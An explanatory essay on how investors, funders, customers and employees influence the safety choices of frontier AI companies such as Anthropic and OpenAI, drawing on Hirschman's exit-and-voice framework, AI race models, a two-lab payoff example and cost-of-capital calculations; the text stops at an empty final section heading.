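# How Investors, Funders, Customers and Employees Influence AI Development

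## How can investors, funders, customers and staff change what an AI company builds?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and only a handful exist, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview page from the research group Epoch AI. Each depends on outside funders, customers and chip suppliers, and on staff whom rivals are keen to hire. These groups can use that dependence to influence what the company does. Some have pressed for safety-oriented choices, which give up speed, revenue or capability to lower the risk of harm, such as delaying a release or refusing a use. Others have pressed companies to drop such choices.

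### What the company needs and who supplies it

Computing power is by far the largest need. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips, many of them in data centres owned by other companies. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. Anthropic is to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

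Investors' money pays for chips before revenue arrives. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC brought in another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six of those investors make chips or rent out computing capacity, so the same firm can have several kinds of leverage at once. Google, which Alphabet owns, has a stake in Anthropic, rents it computing power, offers Claude models to cloud customers and competes with it through Gemini.

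Philanthropic and public funders give far smaller sums, which matter most when a company is young. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

The financial-data company PitchBook (2026) estimated in June 2026 that businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year by April, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Revenue Explodes to $30Bn as Enterprise Demand for Claude Triples* (2026). OpenAI has many more individual subscribers, through ChatGPT.

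Specialist staff could stall a training run by leaving, but they are only part of an AI company's workforce. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in the autumn of 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many are not researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. People in this industry also change jobs easily. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the average tenure of OpenAI's US employees at about 16 months, and nearly half of the company's hires over three years came from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

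### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this kind of pressure come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them there long enough to try.

Investors exit by selling their shares. They use voice when they vote or attach conditions to their money. In 2025, for example, SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a change in the company's corporate structure. Funders exit when they stop giving, as Elon Musk did at OpenAI in 2017 during a dispute over who would control it. Open Philanthropy, another funder, had voice through its seat on OpenAI's board.

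Customers can put pressure on an AI company by cancelling, and that pressure can discourage caution. In early 2026 Anthropic pressed for limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which cut off its sales to the US government and to other firms (Small, 2026, *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*). Customers usually raise concerns more quietly, such as when a bank asks for an outside audit before it signs a contract.

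For staff, exit means resigning. A researcher left Anthropic in 2026, saying that the company was acting irresponsibly and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another employee stayed and used voice, posting on X that the chance of this happening within ten years was above 10%. Financial Express reported both cases in *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

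Managers can learn more from voice (complaining) than from exit (leaving), because a complaint can include a proposed remedy. After an exit, as Griffith (2008) points out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a blog post on Hirschman's idea, the company has to notice the loss, work out why it happened and think of a response. Exit can also weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes the puzzle Hirschman started from, which was why Nigeria's railways competed so badly with trucks. The businesses with cargo to ship, who would have complained loudest, switched to trucks early, and managers did not much mind because the government owned and subsidised the railways. An AI company may have a similar problem when its most worried researchers resign, because they are no longer in meetings to make their arguments.

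Hirschman's scheme also tends to hide a difference between employees and customers. Most people accept that firms try to respond when customers' preferences change, but whether an employer responds to its workers depends much more on who has power over whom. *Hirschman and Voice*, a book chapter on applying his terms to employment, makes this point central. A leading AI researcher with three job offers is in a much stronger position than a newly hired salesperson.

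### From pressure to decision

For any of this to alter what a company builds, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone leaves, threatens to leave, or makes a demand.
2. The company notices a cost, or a gain it could have.
3. Managers connect that cost or gain to a particular choice of theirs.
4. They change the choice.

A concession is a change that a company makes in response to a demand, whether or not it admits the link. Rewards can also influence a company through the same steps. A company that people see as more careful than its rivals may win extra business, raise money more cheaply or hire more easily. This advantage is the company's safety premium, and how large it can be depends on how AI companies compete. Managers can also anticipate these steps and make concessions before anyone acts, which leaves little for an outsider to observe.

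Dissatisfied people often do nothing, a response that Hirschman left out of his model, according to the encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. In AI there are good reasons for inaction. Large business customers are unsure how to measure the risks of the AI they buy, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), so they can hardly reward more careful sellers. Leaving can also take time. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days after its stock-market debut to sell, though staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. There are also few companies to switch to, since OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to hold most of the frontier market, according to Epoch AI.

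When customers do leave, the loss may be too small to notice. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month quit Anthropic, it would lose $24 million a year, about 0.03% of its annualised revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. Two dozen customers spending $1 million a year each could take away as much. Growth also hides losses. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $19 billion in the months around its clash with the Pentagon. Cash in the bank makes losses easier to absorb, a little like the railways' subsidy. Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the $122 billion it had raised in March "gives us flexibility".

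The comparison has limits because Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing "regardless of actual usage", according to its prospectus, while most of its own customers pay by consumption. It owes $69.8 billion within twelve months. Suddenly losing many large customers would hurt the company quickly, which gives them influence that individual subscribers lack unless they leave in very large numbers.

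Some harms never reach the company's accounts at all. Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment to the person making it as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) how widely the return might vary, and λ how much the investor dislikes that variation. Take an expected return of 100 and a σ of 40. A cautious investor with λ at 0.5 values the project at 80, and an enthusiastic one with λ at 0.1 values it at 96, which is why pressure from investors tends to weaken in a boom. More important, E(X) counts private returns. Harm to strangers enters the sum only if a court, an insurer or the investor's own conscience puts it there. The extreme case is in a joke that thezvi makes while comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds: AI might kill everyone, but then both perform identically. An investor choosing between them on financial grounds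 can ignore that possibility entirely.

Managers may notice lost revenue and misread its cause. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, a slowdown by its own standards. Thezvi lists several possible reasons, including customers' dislike of some Claude models, data-retention terms on another, a strong rival model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip. If some customers had also left over safety or the company's stance on military work, nobody could have known from the revenue figure. This is the best argument for customers to say why they are leaving, as the organisers of a boycott do when they publish their reasons.

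Finally, managers may understand what people want and refuse. Anthropic's structure makes refusal easier. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This structure protects managers from investors, whether those investors want less caution or more.

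Competition gives AI companies another reason to refuse, since a company that slows down by itself may hand the lead to a rival. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities together so that safety work can keep up, and will not do so alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded firmer on the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him promising to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing systems. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and Anthropic's response to a rival's next big release would be a fair test of which one holds.

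### Which decisions pressure can reach

Pressure works on particular decisions, and some are much easier to reach than others. Five matter here.

An AI company's decisions about which uses to allow are probably the easiest to influence, because they are written in a contract or a published policy and the affected customer knows about them at once. The Pentagon dispute was about such a decision.

Release timing is harder to influence. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will get them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Outsiders see the launch date but rarely the argument before it, so staff have the best chance of influencing the decision.

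Spending on safety is even harder to influence, because outsiders mostly have to guess how much a company spends. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If a company promised to double its safety staff, outsiders could not check whether it had.

Disclosing information costs an AI company less than changing what it builds, and disclosure is easier to verify. Tomei and colleagues think the other market pressures depend on it, since insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors all need comparable information before they can treat a careful company differently from a careless one.

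A company's lobbying positions are easy to overlook. A company can accept limits on its own conduct while opposing a law that would bind other companies too. OpenAI, for example, opposed California's frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic lists disagreement over the political and social positions it takes, or fails to take, among the risks for its investors.

### Telling a concession from a coincidence

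Companies change their plans constantly, and campaigners are quick to take credit for changes they wanted. Four questions help to judge whether a campaign changed what a company did. Was the demand specific enough to tell whether the company met it? Did the company change more than its language? Did the change last after attention moved on? Could something else explain it, such as a law, a court ruling, a rival's move, or managers who already wanted to do it?

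Sometimes the law clearly explains a company's actions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies going public commonly file long lists of risks, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS. US securities law requires them to disclose material risks, so investors did not have to campaign for this disclosure.

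Managers' own views are much harder to rule out as the cause of a decision. Amodei had called for slower AI development before his company went public, so a cautious decision by Anthropic after a petition is weak evidence that the petition worked. Better evidence comes from companies that publicly resisted a demand and then gave in, or that broke a promise as soon as the pressure lifted.

OpenAI's decision to delay its stock-market listing shows how the tests apply. In a September 2026 interview, amid alarm over researchers' warnings, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year and gave safety as the reason (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The delay didn't meet the demands of the researchers and lawmakers raising the alarm, who wanted slower development and stricter oversight. The change was also small, since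 OpenAI had never announced a date. In June, after a sharp drop in SpaceX's newly listed shares, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing (Business Today, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*). In August, Friar had told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027".

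## Does the market reward the more careful company?

The market rewards a careful AI company when customers would be harmed by carelessness themselves and can tell which companies are careful. Both conditions hold fairly well for a chatbot that makes up legal citations, because users notice, complain and try another one. They hold poorly for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers and customers cannot judge how likely the harm is.

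### Why buyers pay too little for safety

In most industries, companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, accidents damage the seller's reputation, and courts and regulators impose penalties. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) agree that this is true of well-established industries but argue that all of these incentives are weaker in AI.

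One reason the market may not reward the more careful company is that customers can't evaluate a large AI model, just as passengers can't evaluate aviation software. The developer may not know much more, since nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions or test it on every possible input. Buyers could wait and learn from accidents, which is reasonable for ordinary faults but a terrible way to discover irreversible ones.

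The other reason is that the harm often falls on people who never bought anything. For example, courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and its mistakes harm defendants. Lawsuits can make the seller pay for some of the harm, but only up to what it can afford. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million.

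Tomei and colleagues call this a market failure. One symptom they describe is that some AI vendors have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. These promises reassure customers but don't show whether the model is safe.

Making a company pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company without rivals releases a risky model at the right time if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus what customers gain. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of any damage. If it paid for all of it, it would hold back models that were worth releasing. This result applies only to a monopoly. Choi and colleagues find that competition can still push companies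 to release too early, even when liability is set correctly.

### What competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and later work on AI races often returns to it. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

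Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a sliver ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But with n equal teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

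s = μ/(en)

or full safety if μ is at least en. At that point no team gains by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

When μ = 1 and enmity is e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Raising μ, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, makes the race safer, and so does reducing enmity.

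In the model, disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 56% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. AI companies usually publish test scores with their releases, so the real race is closer to the case where the teams know each other's capabilities.

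Adding teams does not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (μ = 5), the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. This is because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

This model is very simple. A critic on LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, objects that each team picks its safety level once and keeps it, whereas a real company might spend far more on safety once its leaders thought the danger was close. The critic also points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A bigger gap for this section is that the model has no customers, only a prize for arriving first.

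*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited budgets instead of random capability. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

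There is also a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect the result to be bad for them on average. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more money can make the outcome safer because some of it goes to safety, but above that number, more money makes things worse.

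Adding firms can make a race more or less safe, depending on how the race is set up, so I think the claim "more firms, less safety" deserves less weight than confident statements of it suggest. *Competitively Irresponsible*, an earlier paper by Polborn (2025), found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that further ones make everyone less reckless.

Polborn's two papers differ in what players choose and what they compete over, so applying either result to real AI companies requires checking which paper's set-up those companies resemble.

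Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

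Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate (how much a lab prefers money sooner), κ how much a month's head start improves its odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the labs chose one speed together, it would be 0.25%, because the prize would go to one of them whatever the speed.

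In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two labs race, 75% when three do, and 81% with four or five. A common speed limit reduces the risk for three labs to 6%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the parameter κ so that three racing labs behave as that scenario assumes. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common limit reduces it to about 4%.

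The size of the catastrophe restrains the labs in Gan's model a little, because each lab's speed adds to the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it restrains nobody, because every player suffers the same loss whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when each player compares its options. How much the prospect of catastrophe restrains a company therefore depends largely on whether its managers believe that their own speed changes the odds or that someone else would cause the same disaster anyway.

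All of this assumes a large advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that companies that move later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Choi and colleagues find that when testing before release is unreliable and companies' models are very similar, companies may even wait too long to release, each hoping that a rival will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

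### Two labs and a safety premium

Since customers play no part in these race models, it is worth adding them to a small one. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast, and each earns the following:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab earns** | 5 | 2 |
| **Fast lab earns** | 8 | 4 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and each earns 4, although each would earn 5 if both were careful.

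Askell and colleagues give a general test for such situations. Let t be a company's confidence that its rival will be careful. Let a be what it earns if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Being careful pays if

ta + (1 − t)b > tc + (1 − t)d

Five things therefore help: more trust, a bigger reward when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners. With the numbers in the table, trust alone isn't enough, because a lab certain that its rival would be careful would still do better by going fast, which earns it 8.

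If one lab is fast and the other careful, and customers move business worth p from the fast lab to the careful one, the fast lab earns 8 − p and the careful lab earns 2 + p. If both labs behave alike, customers have no reason to move.

When p is below 2, both labs still go fast, because a lone careful lab would earn less than the 4 it would get by going fast too.

When p is between 2 and 3, one lab is careful and the other fast. At p = 2.5, the careful lab earns 4.5 and the fast one 5.5. Neither gains by switching, since the careful lab would earn 4 if it sped up and the fast lab would earn 5 if it slowed down. The surer a lab is that its rival will be careful, the more it gains by going fast, which reverses the usual effect of trust. Askell and colleagues also note this exception. A careful company can do reasonably well in this market without making its rival more careful.

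When p is above 3, both labs are careful and earn 5 each. No customers move, because there is no fast lab to leave. A researcher would find no safety premium in the two labs' accounts, even though the threat of losing customers keeps both careful.

Buyers often can't tell which lab is careful, however. If they detect the difference with probability q, the premium a lab can expect is qp. Here is the result for p = 4, which would be more than enough if buyers could always tell:

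| Chance that buyers can tell (q) | Effective premium (4q) | What the labs do | What they earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | Both go fast | 4 each |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | One careful, one fast | 4.4 and 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Both careful | 5 each |

The outcome changes at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75. If customers can tell the difference less than half the time, both labs go fast even when customers care a great deal about safety. Both labs also go fast if p is only 1.8, even when customers see everything.

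A fine on any fast lab adds directly to the premium, so customers don't have to provide the whole incentive to be careful. Neither a fine of 1.6 nor an effective premium of 1.6 would change anything alone, but together they come to 3.2, and both labs are careful.

The numbers in the table are invented, and different ones produce a different game, which is the point of a 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The table also counts only the labs' earnings, so it would look the same even if going fast did enormous harm to people outside the labs.

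### Helping buyers tell the difference

Tomei and colleagues' proposals can be read as ways to raise q, p or both. They start with standard disclosures, such as how a developer intends its model to behave, how the model held up when testers tried to make it misbehave, and how the company allocates its computing power. The last of these could help a rival judge who is ahead, and that kind of information makes the race Armstrong and colleagues describe more dangerous.

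Audits get around some of this, because an outside auditor can look at confidential material and publish only a verdict. They help buyers only if the verdict is public. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each of them to an independent auditor or evaluator and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord doesn't require the companies to publish those results and sets no penalties, so buyers may learn very little. It also doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI. In Gan's model, even if audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

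Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, as they already do for cyberattacks. When insurance for commercial buildings became more expensive, owners put on new roofs to get better rates. AI is harder to insure because so many businesses rely on the same few models, and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could cover a year of very heavy claims, but not the outcomes that worry people most.

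Procurement and due diligence depend on a few large buyers and investors asking questions before they commit. A bank or government department can afford tests that an individual subscriber can't, so the customers who spend most are probably the best able to tell how careful a company is. But large buyers don't always want more caution, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Tomei and colleagues argue largely by analogy with other industries, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. The history of industry self-regulation supports their caution. Askell and colleagues compare a safety body that American nuclear operators set up with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Most observers rate the nuclear body as more successful, perhaps because a government regulator could monitor it and punish its members.

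### Can one careful company pull the others up?

Anthropic's founders had a more ambitious idea than earning a premium. They argued that people worried about AI should build it at the frontier, where they could influence the industry, and that a careful and competitive company would start a "race to the top", in which customers, recruits and regulators would begin to expect the same care from its rivals. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, calls the second claim the load-bearing one. In the two-lab example, such a leader could raise p by changing what customers expect, and raise q by giving them a standard for comparing other labs.

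The best evidence that the market rewards the more careful company is the response to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out how the company would assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies copied Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests, and the approach informed laws in California, New York and the EU. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that followed.

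OpenAI's framework, published that December, fits Anthropic's story well. Later frameworks have another explanation. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul meeting, and Meta published in the month of the Paris one. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong post, points out that Meta published 17 months after Anthropic, which is slow for a race. Anthropic may still deserve credit for writing the template that governments then asked others to follow.

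The same post grants that competition fixes problems users can see. When customers find a model unreliable or untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival with the same fault has to catch up. But getting several companies to improve doesn't ensure that none of them is dangerous, and one dangerous company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The post calls this the adoption problem.

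Publishing a framework also doesn't mean a company will follow it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies, reports that companies tend not to keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. It discusses OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, under the heading "Evading the rules".

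Later that month Anthropic itself narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. In a personal post also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider pointed out that the policy had always let the company drop commitments its rivals didn't match. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that the company had made its own caution depend on its rivals following. GovAI preferred honesty about this to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

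Economic models offer some support for the idea that one company's caution can make its rivals more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the labs respond less. When one of three labs cuts its research to the level a common limit would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the limit would achieve if it bound all three. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to mild restraint by speeding up. Anthropic's clearest successes have been in published frameworks and safeguards, and rivals give up much less by copying those than by slowing down.

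### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think the strategy fails because competing costs so much. Training frontier models takes billions of dollars, which only large investors and technology companies can supply, and they won't spend that much on a company that might refuse on principle to release the result. On this view, a careful company must behave like a profit-maximiser or lose its funding to one that does, and it will drop its safety policies once they become expensive.

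Anthropic's funding is evidence against the strong version of the claim that the market punishes caution. Dubach traces the company from a $124 million round in 2021 to a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, a period when it was advertising its caution. It then refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing. Axios reported that its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, though a download ranking isn't enough to show what customers buy. A company can evidently turn down some business and stay at the frontier.

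Hours after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with models for classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said that its agreement left broad room for military use. Both companies continued to do well, much as the two labs do when p is between 2 and 3.

The critics also expect profit-maximisers to fight regulation, but the models support this less. In the two-lab example with no premium, a purely selfish lab should welcome a rule that made both labs careful, because it would earn 5 instead of 4. Bueno de Mesquita offers this as a reason why AI companies sometimes call for industry-wide rules. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that in practice the companies had stalled regulation for years, and so the race was their own fault. OpenAI's opposition to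 California's SB 1047 fits his account. A lab that expects to win the race may oppose such a rule because it prefers its chance of earning 8 to a certain 5.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens when caution would make a company lose its position. In its revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", but it makes no such promise if a rival is level or ahead.

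## Do investors make AI companies more or less careful?

Investors could push AI companies to be more cautious by charging careless ones more for capital, attaching conditions to funding, or refusing to invest. They seem to have done little of this. The investors whose demands became public in 2026 mostly wanted AI companies to protect their revenue, and the companies' own spending commitments add to that pressure.

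### The price of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors to raise money. If investors want 10% a year, a project that costs $100 million is worth doing only if it brings in at least $110 million a year later. If they want 12%, it must bring in $112 million, and the company drops some of its plans. People who refuse to hold a company's shares hope to raise its cost of capital. When they sell, the price has to fall far enough to attract another buyer, who can then expect a higher return.

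Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large the effect is. Suppose that people who refuse to hold a group of shunned stocks own a fraction γ of all the money in the market, and that everyone else cares only about risk and return. The others must then hold more of the shunned stocks than they would otherwise choose, and they want compensation for it. The extra return they demand is roughly

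MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

where MRP is the market risk premium (the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets), V is the shunned stocks' share of the market's total value, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of shunned stocks and other stocks. If ρ were 1, the two groups would be perfect substitutes, other investors would swap one for the other without complaint, and the effect would be zero.

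In Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides, the risk premium is 6%, its historical level. Ethical funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds. Stocks left out of FTSE4Good, a widely used ethical index, made up 27% of the market's value, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. The formula then gives

6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. A company that would have paid investors 10% pays 10.0044% instead. The answer stays small under more generous assumptions:

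| Assumption | γ | V | ρ | Extra return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Highest industry estimate of ethical money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Narrower group of shunned stocks | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who refuse to hold certain companies' shares would need to own more than 80% of the market to change those companies' plans significantly. They also found that when a company joined the FTSE4Good index, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

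A campaign against one AI company would probably be no more effective. Suppose that investors with 10% of all the money refused to hold a company worth 3% of the market, and that its returns had a correlation of only 0.6 with other stocks. The extra return would be 1.3 basis points. The formula assumes that shunned stocks are about as volatile as the market, but AI shares can be much more volatile. If the company's shares were twice as volatile as the market, the effect would be four times as large, or about 5 basis points. On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from the public, that would be around $42 million a year, which is less than Anthropic takes in every five hours at its October rate of sales.

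The formula describes a market where anyone can buy any stock. A private company that wants tens of billions of dollars has far fewer possible backers, so a refusal by one large investor could matter more. But the pool of backers has grown. Big technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds have all put money into OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, and hedge funds, pension funds and university endowments now often invest before a company goes public.

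### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen assume that some investors will abstain from investing. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) ask which investors would choose to do so, and whether they would do better to keep their shares and vote. In their example, a polluting company can spend d to prevent harm h to the public, and each investor puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on other people's welfare.

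Take a shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company and expects to cast the deciding vote. If the company pays for the clean-up she loses sd, and the world as a whole gains h − d. She votes for it if

λ(h − d) > sd

Suppose a safety measure costs the company $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $1,000, and she will vote for the measure if she values a dollar to other people, including the other shareholders, at more than a four-millionth of a dollar to herself. Someone who owns 10% loses $100 million and has to value other people's dollars at about 2.5 cents. Small shareholders are therefore the best judges of such questions, and if most of them care even slightly about other people, a majority will vote for the measure.

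Selling works much less well than voting in this model. Selfish investors buy some of what the others sell, so if 10% of investors leave, fewer than 10% of companies clean up. Investors also have little reason to sell, and nobody does unless the most concerned would pay most of the clean-up cost by themselves. Given the levels of concern that experiments find in real people, Broccardo and colleagues expect no one to sell unless the harm is extreme. Selling can also do damage by pushing a company into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents. It beats voting only when most investors are purely selfish, because they would vote against any costly measure.

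An AI catastrophe might well count as extreme harm, but Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows how large the harm is, and people disagree about that for AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the companies were gambling with everyone's lives, while President Trump dismissed such fears. A shareholder who agrees with Trump will vote against expensive precautions however much she cares about strangers.

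Shareholders' votes must also be able to change a company's decisions. Broccardo and colleagues point to Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes, so other shareholders could not overrule him. At Anthropic the founders have a majority on ordinary matters, so an unhappy public shareholder can do little except sell. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. On the arithmetic above, paying for safety costs them far more than it costs an ordinary shareholder, so how careful Anthropic is depends a lot on whether they care about the danger as much as they say.

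### Money with conditions

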